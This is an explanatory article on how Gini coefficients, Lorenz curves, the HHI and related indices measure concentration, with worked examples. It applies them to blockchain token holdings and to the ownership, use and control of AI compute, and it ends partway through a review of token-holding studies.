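# Measuring the Concentration of AI Compute and Model Access with Gini Coefficients and Lorenz Curves

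## The measures, the token analogy and AI compute

The Gini coefficient is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how unequally the members of a population share a total. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large population has nearly everything. Economists use it mainly for incomes and wealth. They usually report it alongside the Lorenz curve, the graph from which it derives, and top shares, such as the fraction of all wealth that the richest 1% own. Since the 2010s, researchers have also computed these statistics for blockchain tokens, which are digital assets whose holdings anyone can look up.

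Compute, the capacity to run AI calculations, is another total that a population shares unequally. Specialised chips in data centres supply it. Companies need a great deal of compute to train a leading AI model, and more to run the model for customers. Wealth-style statistics seem well suited to measuring who owns AI chips, since one can count the chips, add them up and, with some effort, work out who owns them. But ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

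### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The American economist Max Lorenz proposed his curve in 1905 to compare distributions of wealth. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced his coefficient in 1912.

A Lorenz curve shows how a total is divided among a population ranked from poorest to richest. The horizontal axis gives the fraction p of the population, counted from the poorest, and the vertical axis gives the share of the total that this fraction holds. The curve runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If all holdings are equal, the poorest half has half the total, and the curve is a straight diagonal called the line of equality. With any inequality, the curve falls below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the line, divided by the area of the triangle under the line. Since the triangle has an area of one half, the coefficient is twice the area between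 the curve and the line. *Google matrix of Bitcoin network* (2017) applies this definition to Bitcoin payments.

An example from *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* (2021), a post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shows the arithmetic. Four holders have 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, for a total of 15 and a mean of 3.75.

| Holders counted, poorest first | Fraction of population | Units so far | Share of total |
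|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.467 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

The area under the straight lines joining these five points is 0.308. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the gap is 0.192, and twice the gap is 0.383.

There are two ways to reach the same number without drawing anything. One works from the differences between holders. For n holders with amounts x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, the formula in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) is

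G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two holders' holdings, divided by the mean holding. The six pairs in the example differ by 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 23. The double sum includes every pair in both orders and compares each holder with itself, so it has 16 differences, which total 46 and average 2.875. Dividing by 2 × 3.75 gives 0.383, which means that two holders picked at random differ, on average, by 77% of the mean holding.

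The other formula needs only a sorted list. Give the smallest holder rank 1 and the largest rank n, multiply each amount by its rank, and compute

G = 2 Σ i·xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n.

Here the ranked sum is 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×4 + 4×8 = 49. Doubling it gives 98, dividing by 4 × 15 = 60 gives 1.633, and subtracting 5/4 gives 0.383 again.

### Top shares, the HHI, the effective number and the Nakamoto coefficient

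Inequality and concentration in a few hands are different properties. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* gives the clearest example, a population of one, which has a Gini coefficient of 0 because the single holder has no one to be unequal to, even though the population is completely centralised. The other four measures depend mostly on the largest holders, and they change quite differently from the Gini coefficient when two big holders merge or when many holders with nothing are added.

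The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of the total that a given number of the largest holders have. In the example, the top-one share is 8/15, or 53%, and the top-two share is 12/15, or 80%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, uses the whole list. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ xᵢ² / (Σ xᵢ)².

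Squaring gives large holders most of the weight. For holdings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, the squares add up to 85, and the holder of 8 units accounts for 64 of that. Dividing 85 by 225, the square of the total, gives an HHI of 0.378. This is also the probability that two units picked at random belong to the same holder, if the first is put back before the second is picked. Many authors square percentages instead of fractions and would write 3,778 for these holdings, so their figures need to be divided by 10,000 to match this scale.

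If n holders have equal shares, the HHI is 1/n. The effective number, 1/HHI, is therefore the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index. For the four holders here, it is 225/85, or about 2.65.

The Nakamoto coefficient, the newest of the measures, comes from the blockchain field and is named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. *Quantifying Decentralization* (Srinivasan and Lee, 2017) defines it as the smallest number of parties who together hold at least 51% of a system's capacity, to measure how many an attacker would have to compromise to control the system. Buterin's version, now the usual one, requires more than half. In the four-holder example, the coefficient is 1 under both definitions because the holder of 8 has 53% of the total. Srinivasan and Lee also allow other thresholds for systems where half is not what matters. At a 75% threshold, the coefficient in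 the example would be 2.

### Tokens, addresses and public ledgers

A blockchain is a digital ledger of signed transactions, with copies kept on many computers. *Blockchain Networks* (Lesavre, Varin and Yaga, 2021), an overview from the US standards agency NIST, describes a token as a representation of an asset that typically relies on such a ledger. Tokens are held at addresses, which are short strings of letters and digits that software derives from users' public keys. Whoever has the matching private key can sign a transfer of the tokens at an address.

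Data on who pays whom are normally scarce, because banks and their customers treat them as sensitive. Bitcoin's complete list of transactions is public, and *Do the rich get richer?* (2013) was an early attempt to take advantage of this. Its authors extracted the time and amount of every payment, rebuilt the network of transactions and followed how wealth accumulated in it. More than a decade later Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, describe such ledgers as a "public laboratory". For two tokens on Ethereum they took everything that each address had ever received, subtracted everything it had sent, and so obtained a balance for 885,011 addresses in one case and 386,029 in the other. No survey of household wealth comes near that coverage. (The ranked-sum formula earns its keep at this scale. Comparing every address with every other in the larger ledger would take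 some 783 billion subtractions.)

There was also a claim to test, because supporters of blockchains promised systems without a centre. Srinivasan and Lee complained that most discussion of decentralisation lacked numbers. They saw a likeness between "too much inequality" and "too much centralization", so they borrowed economists' tools for measuring inequality. *Crypto-Microeconomics* (2026) continues the practice. It sorts the entities that hold Bitcoin into classes of economic agent, then computes a Gini coefficient for each class along with the shares of its top 1%, 5% and 20%.

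The weak point is that addresses don't correspond one-to-one with people. One user can create any number of addresses. A custodian, such as an exchange, may hold many customers' assets under keys that it alone controls, and programs that run on a blockchain have their own addresses. Anyone who computes an index therefore has to choose a population, the list of units to compute it over. Liu and colleagues list the choice between addresses and entities as one of four decisions that the analyst can't settle with data. The ledger does provide an exact balance for every address.

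### How compute reaches a customer

AI compute has no such ledger, and it passes through several companies before anyone uses it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes this supply chain. Nvidia, AMD and a few others design the chips, and factories, mostly in Asia, make them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished modules into servers and racks, which a data-centre operator installs and supplies with power, cooling and networking. Some operators use the machines for their own work, while cloud companies rent computing capacity to outsiders. The biggest cloud companies belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and in some counts Oracle, though Meta has built its fleet mainly for itself. AI developers train and run models on this capacity, and their customers pay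 either by subscription or per million text tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

Each stage has its own population, and the early ones are very concentrated. In 2025 the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cited estimates that Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) used in AI. It also quoted the management of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, as saying in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators were made with its technologies. These are shares of what companies sell or make, so they can't be used to work out who ends up with the chips.

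Developers get their compute in three ways. A few own it, as xAI did before SpaceX acquired the company. Epoch AI describes xAI as the only major company that only developed AI and owned most of the compute it used. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and other providers. Laboratories inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, receive an allocation from their parent company, which has other uses for the same machines. Google also rents capacity to outside customers, and Meta needs much of its own to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

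Cloud companies commonly charge by the GPU-hour, and large customers negotiate contracts that commit them to a minimum spend. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers, which suits much AI work. For chips that do not support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance instead.

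One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, and one Amazon Trainium2 equals about 0.66. If one company has a million TPUv7s and another has a million Trainium2s, they are equal by chip count, and the Gini coefficient is 0. Measured in H100e, they have 2.3 million and 0.66 million, so the first company has 78% of the total and the Gini coefficient is 0.28.

H100e is based on chips' stated specifications, so two fleets with the same H100e can deliver different amounts of useful work, depending on memory, networking and software. An idle chip also counts as much as a busy one. Token balances need no conversion to a common unit, because every unit of the same currency has the same value.

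### Owner, user and controller

The party with the private key to a token in a private wallet normally holds the token, benefits from it and decides where it goes. Custodians, who hold tokens for others, are the main exception. With AI chips, different parties routinely fill these roles: the owner holds the chips, the user is the party whose work runs on them, and the controller can decide what runs or stop it.

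Even the owner of a data centre is not always obvious. Outside investors may hold part of it through a joint venture, and lenders may have a claim on it as collateral, so Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without strict legal criteria. When a developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI's ownership figures count the chips under the cloud company, so the figures don't change when the user does. In May 2026, for example, SpaceX agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. SpaceX remained the owner of the chips, which its own AI laboratory had been using.

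The user of the compute can be just as hard to identify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. When a business sends a request to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the model is OpenAI's, while the chips and the customer relationship are Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls it debatable whether this is "OpenAI compute", because OpenAI has no operational control over it. OpenAI may be unable to move that capacity to its own research, which it could do with machines it rents directly.

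Control can also be divided between a tenant and a cloud company. The tenant chooses which model to train, but the cloud company can physically switch the machines off, and the contract governs when it may do so. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) places compute providers between AI companies and regulators because developers often depend on the providers' infrastructure for large-scale training and deployment.

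Suppose four companies own 1, 2, 4 and 8 million H100e of chips, and the largest owner rents 7 million of its 8 million to a fifth company that owns none. The list of owners is unchanged, with a top share of 53% and a Nakamoto coefficient of 1. The list of users is now 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7, with a top share of 47% and a Nakamoto coefficient of 2, and the largest user is a company that owns no chips. If the largest owner can end the lease at will, a list of controllers might look like the list of owners again. If the lease binds it for years, the fifth company has a better claim to be counted as the controller of the rented chips. The formulas can be applied to any of these lists, so anyone using them to measure AI compute has to decide first what counts as holding it.

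## What each index responds to

The Gini coefficient is a relative measure, so it depends only on how holders compare with one another. The HHI, an absolute measure, also depends on how many holders there are. If two firms split a market equally, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 0.5. If two thousand firms do, the Gini coefficient is still 0 but the HHI is 0.0005.

### Relative and absolute measures

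A little algebra shows how the number of holders enters the HHI. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation of the holdings divided by their mean. Like the Gini coefficient, it stays the same if every holder gains an identical twin. Let σ² be the variance, which is the mean of the squared holdings minus the square of the mean. The squared holdings then add up to n(σ² + x̄²). The total of all holdings is nx̄, and its square is n²x̄². Dividing one by the other gives

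HHI = n(σ² + x̄²) / (n²x̄²) = (1 + CV²)/n.

For the earlier holdings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, the variance is 7.19 and CV² is 0.511, so the HHI is 1.511/4, or 0.378, as before. The effective number is the reciprocal of the HHI, n/(1 + CV²), so it falls as the holdings become more unequal.

The link between CV and HHI is one case of a general pattern. Marfels (1971) listed desirable properties for inequality measures and for concentration measures, and concluded that every inequality measure that qualifies has a corresponding concentration measure, and vice versa.

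| Inequality measure | Concentration measure | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation, CV | HHI | HHI = (1 + CV²)/n |
| Gini coefficient, G | Rosenbluth index, R | R = 1/(n(1 − G)) |
| Theil index, T | Shannon entropy, H | H = ln n − T |

The Rosenbluth index, R = 1/(2Σ i·sᵢ − 1), weights each share by its rank, where sᵢ is the share of the holder ranked i, counting from the largest. It also equals 1/(n(1 − G)), where G is the Gini coefficient, so a reader who has a published Gini coefficient and knows n can calculate R. For the four holders, R is 1/(4 × 0.617), or 0.405. Without n, the Gini coefficient does not determine concentration, because the same value can occur with a handful of firms or a million. Shannon entropy is −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which is high when many holders have similar shares. The Theil index is the average of (xᵢ/x̄) ln(xᵢ/x̄).

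The two traditions have opposite rules for what should happen to an index when every holder splits into k equal parts. Economists who study inequality require the index to stay the same, which they call the population principle. Hall and Tideman (1967), in *Measures of Concentration*, proposed that every concentration measure should, among other properties, fall to 1/k of its old value. The HHI meets this condition, which is why a thousandfold split takes it from 0.5 to 0.0005. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, objects that no real market ever changes in this way and that nobody has given a rigorous reason for the rule.

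### Mergers

Suppose three firms have 1, 1 and 2 units. The Gini coefficient is 0.167 and the HHI is 0.375. If the two small firms merge, leaving two firms with 2 units each, the Gini coefficient falls to 0 and the HHI rises to 0.5. The lower Gini coefficient correctly shows that inequality has fallen, because the surviving firms are equal. But anyone who uses it to measure concentration will wrongly conclude that the merger made the market less concentrated.

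The same thing happens in less contrived markets. *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm* (Du Pisanie, 2013) considers five firms with 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of sales. If the two smallest merge, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.320 to 0.175, while the HHI rises slightly from 0.265 to 0.275. If the two largest merge instead, both indices rise, by coincidence to the same value of 0.475. A merger can therefore raise or lower the Gini coefficient, depending on which firms merge.

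A merger always raises the HHI. When firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the index, which adds 2ab. Merging the two smallest firms adds 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01, and merging the two largest adds 2 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.21.

A merger can be treated as two steps. In the example with 1, 1 and 2 units, one small firm first transfers everything to the other, leaving 0, 2 and 2. The distribution becomes more unequal, and the Gini coefficient doubles from 0.167 to 0.333. The empty firm is then removed from the list, and the coefficient drops to 0. The HHI rises to 0.5 at the first step and does not change at the second. The misleading fall in the Gini coefficient therefore comes entirely from removing a firm with nothing.

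### Holders with nothing

Adding such firms has the opposite effect. Suppose n holders have a total of T units and a Gini coefficient of G, which means that the differences between them, counted in both orders, add up to 2nTG. Now add m units of population with nothing. Each differs from every holder by that holder's whole amount, so the new differences add 2mT to the sum. The formula's denominator, twice the squared population times the mean, becomes 2(n + m)T. The new coefficient is

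G′ = (m + nG)/(n + m).

Four units with holdings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have a Gini coefficient of 0.38. Adding 4 units that hold nothing raises it to 0.69, and adding 96 instead raises it to 0.975. The HHI stays at 0.378 in each case, because adding zeros changes neither the existing shares nor the sum of their squares.

An analyst can therefore push the Gini coefficient as close to 1 as they like by including more non-owners in the population. Five equal owners of AI chips have a coefficient of 0. Adding 45 companies that own none raises it to 0.9, and adding 495 instead raises it to 0.99. The top-five share is 100% and the Nakamoto coefficient is 3 in all three cases. Top shares avoid this problem only if they cover a fixed number of holders. The share of the top 1% rises as the analyst adds non-owners, because 1% of a longer list includes more of the large holders.

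Among other properties, Kvålseth requires a concentration index to stay the same when people or firms with no share are added. This requirement would be wrong for a measure of income inequality, because people without any income belong to the population, and ignoring them would miss the worst-off. Whether an index should count zeros depends on whether there is a natural list of people or firms that ought to have a share, such as the residents of a country.

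When newcomers take small shares of a market rather than none, the HHI falls and the Gini coefficient rises. If six small firms enter du Pisanie's five-firm market and take 1% each, with the others shrinking in proportion, the HHI falls from 0.265 to 0.235. This makes sense because customers have more sellers to choose from and the big firms are slightly smaller. The Gini coefficient nearly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.62, although du Pisanie counts it among the measures that fall in this case. A single newcomer to the five-firm market would have to take more than about 42% of it to raise the HHI.

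### Small populations

The formula for added zeros also gives the Gini coefficient's maximum. A single holder has G = 0, and adding n − 1 units that hold nothing raises G to (n − 1)/n. The maximum is therefore 0.5 for two units, 0.8 for five and 0.98 for fifty, so a coefficient of 0.75 is close to the maximum in a market of five firms but not in a market of fifty.

A second version of the coefficient removes this ceiling by dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n²:

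G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄) = G × n/(n − 1).

The change is equivalent to leaving out each holder's comparison with itself. It raises the coefficient for the four holders from 0.383 to 0.511. If one holder has everything, G* is 1 for any population of two or more.

In *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)”*, Ray (2021) explains what economists gain and lose with each version. The discussion began when an economics textbook gave a Gini coefficient of 1 for two people, one of whom has all the income. The usual formula gives 0.5. Supporters of G* find 1 the natural answer because two people can't be more unequal than that. They want an index to run from 0 to 1 for any population size, a property known as strong comparability.

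However, G* violates the population principle. If each of the two people gains an identical twin, two people have one unit each and two have nothing. G is still 0.5, but G* falls from 1 to 0.667. Ray finds some of the consequences absurd. By G*, one person having everything in a society of two is exactly as unequal as one person having everything in a society of a million. If two people share everything in the society of a million, G* is slightly below 1, so that society counts as more equal than the society of two. Ray also disputes that an index ought to reach 1 just because a small population has no room for more inequality. He argues that what is possible shouldn't affect how we judge what is actual, just as a shopper's budget doesn't affect which goods the shopper prefers. He concedes that this isn't a logical refutation, and the economist Rajiv Sethi, to whom he was replying, holds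 that no version is uniquely correct.

Statisticians use G* for a different reason. They treat the holders as a sample from an underlying distribution and ask whether the index is correct on average. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed that the ordinary coefficient is too low in small populations for three common income distributions, and argued that the problem is much more general. According to Deltas, the bias has often misled people about trends in industry concentration because it changes as the number of firms changes.

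If firm sizes follow an exponential distribution, the true Gini coefficient is 0.5, but the ordinary coefficient averages 0.5 × (n − 1)/n, which is 0.49 for fifty firms and 0.40 for five. This follows because the exponential belongs to the gamma family of distributions, for which the corrected coefficient G* is correct on average at every sample size. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) gives a new proof of that result. An industry that shrank from fifty firms to five would therefore, on average, appear to have become more equal, even if the underlying distribution of sizes had not changed.

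G* can also be biased outside the gamma family. Deltas found that some bias remains after the adjustment and can go in either direction. Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo (2023), in *Exploring and correcting the bias in the estimation of the Gini measure*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 from each of several distributions. For heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few values are enormous, the estimates were as much as 25% too low when inequality was high, and the n/(n − 1) correction couldn't fix this. A sample of 50 usually misses the rare, enormous values that account for much of the inequality. In *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025), G* was too high on average for samples of 10 to 16 from a mixture of two gamma distributions.

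None of this matters if the list is complete and the question is only how its members share a total. Four firms that make up a whole market aren't a sample, so their coefficient has no sampling bias. The correction is useful for comparing groups of different sizes, as in Deltas's study of shipping cartels. With the adjusted coefficient, and after controlling for market characteristics, large cartels had the same spread of relative firm sizes as small ones. The correction doesn't help with mergers. For the firms with 1, 1 and 2 units, G* falls from 0.25 to 0 when the two smaller firms merge.

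### When Lorenz curves cross

Even with the population fixed, two very different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. In *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient*, Buterin compares two dystopias. In dystopia A, half the people share everything equally and the other half have nothing. In dystopia B, one person has half of everything and everyone else shares the rest equally. The table gives the results for 1,000 people.

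| Measure | A: half the people share everything | B: one person has half |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Largest share | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| HHI | 0.002 | 0.250 |
| Effective number | 500 | 4.0 |
| Theil index | 0.693 | 2.761 |
| Mean log deviation | infinite | 0.685 |

The difference between the Gini coefficients disappears as the population grows. Buterin objects that the coefficient combines two problems, deprivation in dystopia A and the power of one person in dystopia B. By contrast, the HHI is 125 times as high in B as in A.

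A's Lorenz curve stays at zero until the halfway point and then rises in a straight line to the corner. B's curve rises gently to one half and then steeply at the far right. The curves cross where the poorest two thirds of the people have one third of the total. B's curve is higher to the left of that point and A's is higher to the right. The areas between the curves on each side are equal, so A and B have the same Gini coefficient.

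We can say which of two distributions is more unequal without a further value judgement only if their Lorenz curves don't cross. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, compared distributions with the same mean by their total utility, assuming that an extra unit is worth less to someone who already has more. If one Lorenz curve is above the other at some points and never below it, the distribution with the higher curve has at least as much total utility under any such utility function. If the curves cross, which distribution has more total utility depends on the utility function.

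The dystopias illustrate the second case. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of holdings is worth the same, A is infinitely bad because half its people have nothing. If holdings are instead worth their face value up to twice the mean and any excess is worth nothing, then with a mean of 1, average utility is 1 in A but only 0.502 in B, because almost all of the richest person's fortune is wasted. The preferred dystopia therefore depends on whether someone cares more about destitution, which favors B, or waste at the top, which favors A.

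When the curves don't cross, there is nothing to argue about, provided that the index has four basic properties. The World Bank's *In defense of the Gini Coefficient*, a post by the economist Francisco Ferreira, lists them:

- Symmetry: it makes no difference who holds which amount.
- Scale invariance: doubling every holding changes nothing.
- The population principle: adding an identical twin for everyone changes nothing.
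- The transfer principle: inequality rises if a poorer person gives something to a richer one.

All indices with these properties rank two distributions the same way if their Lorenz curves don't cross. In Ferreira's example, Brazil's curve for 2007 is above its curve for 1995 everywhere, so income inequality fell by any such index. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 2008; written in 1973) shows which comparisons remain possible when the curves cross, if one also assumes that a transfer matters more lower down the distribution.

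The last two rows of the table show the advantage of measures that concentrate on one end. The mean log deviation, also known as the Theil L index, is the logarithm of the mean holding minus the mean of the logarithms:

MLD = ln x̄ − (1/n) Σ ln xᵢ.

With logarithmic utility, the mean log deviation is the average utility lost because people don't all have the mean. For holdings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units it is 0.282. Average utility would be the same if everyone had 2.83 units, about 75% of the mean, so this inequality is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the units. The measure is very sensitive to the bottom of the distribution and becomes infinite if anyone has nothing. It is therefore useful for detecting dystopia A, but unusable for a list of chip owners that includes companies without chips.

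The Theil index, or Theil T, weights each holder by the amount held, so it depends more on the largest holders. It is four times as high in dystopia B as in A. But it is a relative measure and rises when units that hold nothing are added, while its counterpart, Shannon entropy, stays the same. Marfels considered entropy the best of the concentration measures, and *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* recommends it for blockchains.

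Concentration measures can also rank the same distributions differently. Hannah and Kay proposed a family of effective numbers, (Σ sᵢ^α)^(1/(1 − α)), in which a higher α gives more weight to large holders. In dystopia A the effective number is 500 for any α, because 500 people have equal shares. In dystopia B it is 1,000 at α = 0, which counts the holders. It falls to 63 as α approaches 1, where it is the exponential of entropy, and to 4 at α = 2, where it is 1/HHI. For very high values of α it approaches 2, the reciprocal of the largest share. B therefore looks less concentrated than A at the lowest values of α and more concentrated at higher ones. Measuring B's concentration requires deciding how much the 999 small holders matter when one person has half.

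### The case for the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient has advantages over the measures many of its critics recommend. Ferreira, responding to a magazine column in which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton criticised it, agrees that no single number can describe a distribution. But the Gini coefficient satisfies the transfer principle everywhere in the distribution, meaning that it rises whenever money moves from a poorer person to a richer one, and some popular alternatives don't. The share of the top 1% doesn't change if everyone in the bottom 90% gives money to people between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Ratios such as 90th-percentile income divided by 10th-percentile income are worse, because they can fall when such a transfer should make them rise.

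The Nakamoto coefficient has the same weakness as the top share. It is 1 whether two firms split a market 51% to 49% or 99% to 1%, while the HHI is 0.50 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The HHI and the Gini coefficient both satisfy the transfer principle, which is a reason to prefer either of them to a simple count or share, but not a reason to prefer the Gini coefficient to the HHI.

The HHI and the Gini coefficient weight transfers differently. Kvålseth takes two markets of four firms and moves 5% of each market from the smallest firm to the largest. In the more even market, the shares go from 30, 30, 20 and 20 to 35, 30, 20 and 15, and the HHI rises by 0.015. In the market with a dominant firm, they go from 70, 15, 10 and 5 to 75, 15, 10 and 0, and the HHI rises by 0.070. The Gini coefficient rises by 0.075 in both, because its weights depend only on rank and both transfers go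 from the bottom rank to the top.

Creedy (2021) points out in *Distributional Comparisons Using the Gini Inequality Measure* that large gains at the top have little effect in a big population because of these rank weights, and that people concerned mainly with top incomes would have little use for the measure. The rank weights also prevent one very large holding from dominating the Gini the way it can dominate the HHI.

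Creedy also doubts that everyone accepts the transfer principle. If three people have 5, 20 and 30 units and the richest gives 5 to the middle one, the distribution becomes 5, 25 and 25, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.24. But the poorest person has gained nothing and is now further behind the middle one.

The coefficient does have a simple interpretation, which Creedy credits to Amartya Sen. If you pick two people at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, the poorer one's holding will on average equal the mean holding times (1 − G). For holdings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, that is 3.75 × 0.617, or 2.31. Economists can also calculate the Gini coefficient when some holders have nothing, and use it to compare a country of five million people with one of three hundred million. Du Pisanie suspects that it is popular among students of industry simply because they can calculate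 it from grouped data when statistical offices keep the figures for individual firms secret.

### Markets of five to fifty firms

Most lists of AI chip owners, cloud companies or frontier developers have between five and fifty names. For populations of this size, the properties that Hannah and Kay (1977) required of an index in *The Measurement of Concentration* are a better guide than those required of income inequality measures. In du Pisanie's summary, an index must meet four conditions. If the largest firms in one market have a higher combined share than the same number of largest firms in another, whatever that number is, the first market's index must be higher. The index must also rise when customers move from a smaller firm to a larger one, rise when firms merge, and fall when a firm of below-average size enters.

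Du Pisanie compared a range of measures in 11 made-up markets. The HHI, the rest of the Hannah and Kay family, the Rosenbluth index and entropy moved in the right direction every time. The Gini coefficient did not, and neither did the combined share of the largest three, four or five firms. These failures are of different seriousness. A top share sometimes stays put when it ought to move, but as Hannah and Kay noted, it never moves the wrong way. Hall and Tideman found it deficient in theory and not very different from the HHI in practice. The Gini coefficient does move the wrong way, and it can rank markets strangely:

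| Market | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with 95%, one with 5% | 0.45 | 0.905 |
| One firm with 80%, four with 5% each | 0.60 | 0.650 |
| One firm with 55%, nine with 5% each | 0.45 | 0.325 |

In markets like these, with one large firm and several equal small ones, the Gini coefficient is the large firm's share minus 1/n, where n is the number of firms. So the near-monopoly in the top row has the same Gini coefficient as a market of ten firms, and a lower one than a market of five.

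The choice of index has changed the conclusions of research. Du Pisanie recounts a dispute over concentration in South African manufacturing. Fourie and Smit used the Gini coefficient and found that concentration tended to increase between 1972 and 1982. Leach reworked the figures with the Rosenbluth index and found a decline. When he instead counted how many firms it took to reach 80% of sales, a measure closely related to the Nakamoto coefficient, he found no upward trend.

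Incomplete data are another reason to prefer the HHI for a short list. Suppose an analyst knows that the five largest firms have 30%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a market, but not how smaller firms divide the remaining 20%. The HHI is 0.175 if there are four smaller firms with 5% each and 0.166 if there are 45 of equal size, so the analyst can report roughly 0.17 without knowing the division. The Gini coefficient is 0.38 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so it depends mainly on the part of the market that nobody has measured.

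The HHI also has faults. Kvålseth considers ten firms, one with 55% and the others with 5% each, which is halfway between equal shares and a monopoly. The HHI for ten firms runs from 0.1 to 1, so he argues that it should be 0.55 here, but it is 0.325. He proposes dividing each firm's share by its rank and adding up the results, which gives a value halfway along that index's range. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* objects that the HHI becomes vanishingly small when there are many holders. This is a problem with hundreds of thousands of addresses, but hardly with fifty firms, where the HHI can't go below 0.02. The effective number avoids the problem anyway.

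Every index depends on counting the right units. Du Pisanie notes that official statistics often treat subsidiaries as separate firms, even when a parent company makes their decisions. Four equal firms have an HHI of 0.25, but if two of them have the same owner, the HHI should be 0.375. Buterin adds that the harm from concentration also depends on how easily the large holders can collude, which can't be determined from their shares alone.

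## What studies of token holdings found

Published Gini coefficients for Bitcoin holdings range from about 0.33 to more than 0.99, although researchers all have access to the same ledger. Kuśmierz and Overko (2022) report the low figure in *How centralized is decentralized?* as a long-run average for the 30 richest addresses. Srinivasan and Lee calculated the high figure for all addresses. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues recount in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that critics have used a figure of 0.88 to call Bitcoin more unequal than any country. The figures differ mainly because researchers make different decisions about which addresses to include and whether an address counts as a holder.

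### Where to cut the list

Srinivasan and Lee included only Bitcoin addresses with at least 185 bitcoins, worth about $500,000 in July 2017, and set an equivalent limit for Ethereum. Many addresses hold "dust", amounts too small to be worth spending, and including these alone pushes the Gini coefficient above 0.99. Counting all seven billion people on Earth has the same effect, because nearly all of them had no Bitcoin. With the limit, the coefficient measures inequality among large holders, which might interest a government that wanted to seize a large part of the currency by pursuing a few people. Srinivasan and Lee called the limit imperfect, and the data give no reason to choose 185 over 100 or 500.

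Kuśmierz and Overko instead selected addresses by rank, following the 30, 50 and 100 richest for each of 14 assets until January 2022. Seven of the assets, such as Bitcoin, had their own blockchains, and the other seven were issued on Ethereum. They wanted short lists because some blockchains let a committee of a few dozen large holders approve transactions. The table gives averages over time for six of the assets.

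| Asset | Gini, top 30 | Gini, top 100 | Nakamoto, top 30 | Nakamoto, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.33 | 0.47 | 8.8 | 18.1 |
| Bitcoin Cash | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 21.2 |
| Ether | 0.42 | 0.50 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Dogecoin | 0.57 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Uniswap | 0.53 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Chainlink | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Their main finding is that the assets issued on Ethereum are more concentrated than the others. With 100 addresses, the seven Ethereum assets have Gini coefficients of 0.69 to 0.91, and the others have coefficients of 0.40 to 0.67. With 30 addresses, the ranges overlap slightly because Dogecoin has a higher coefficient than three of the Ethereum assets.

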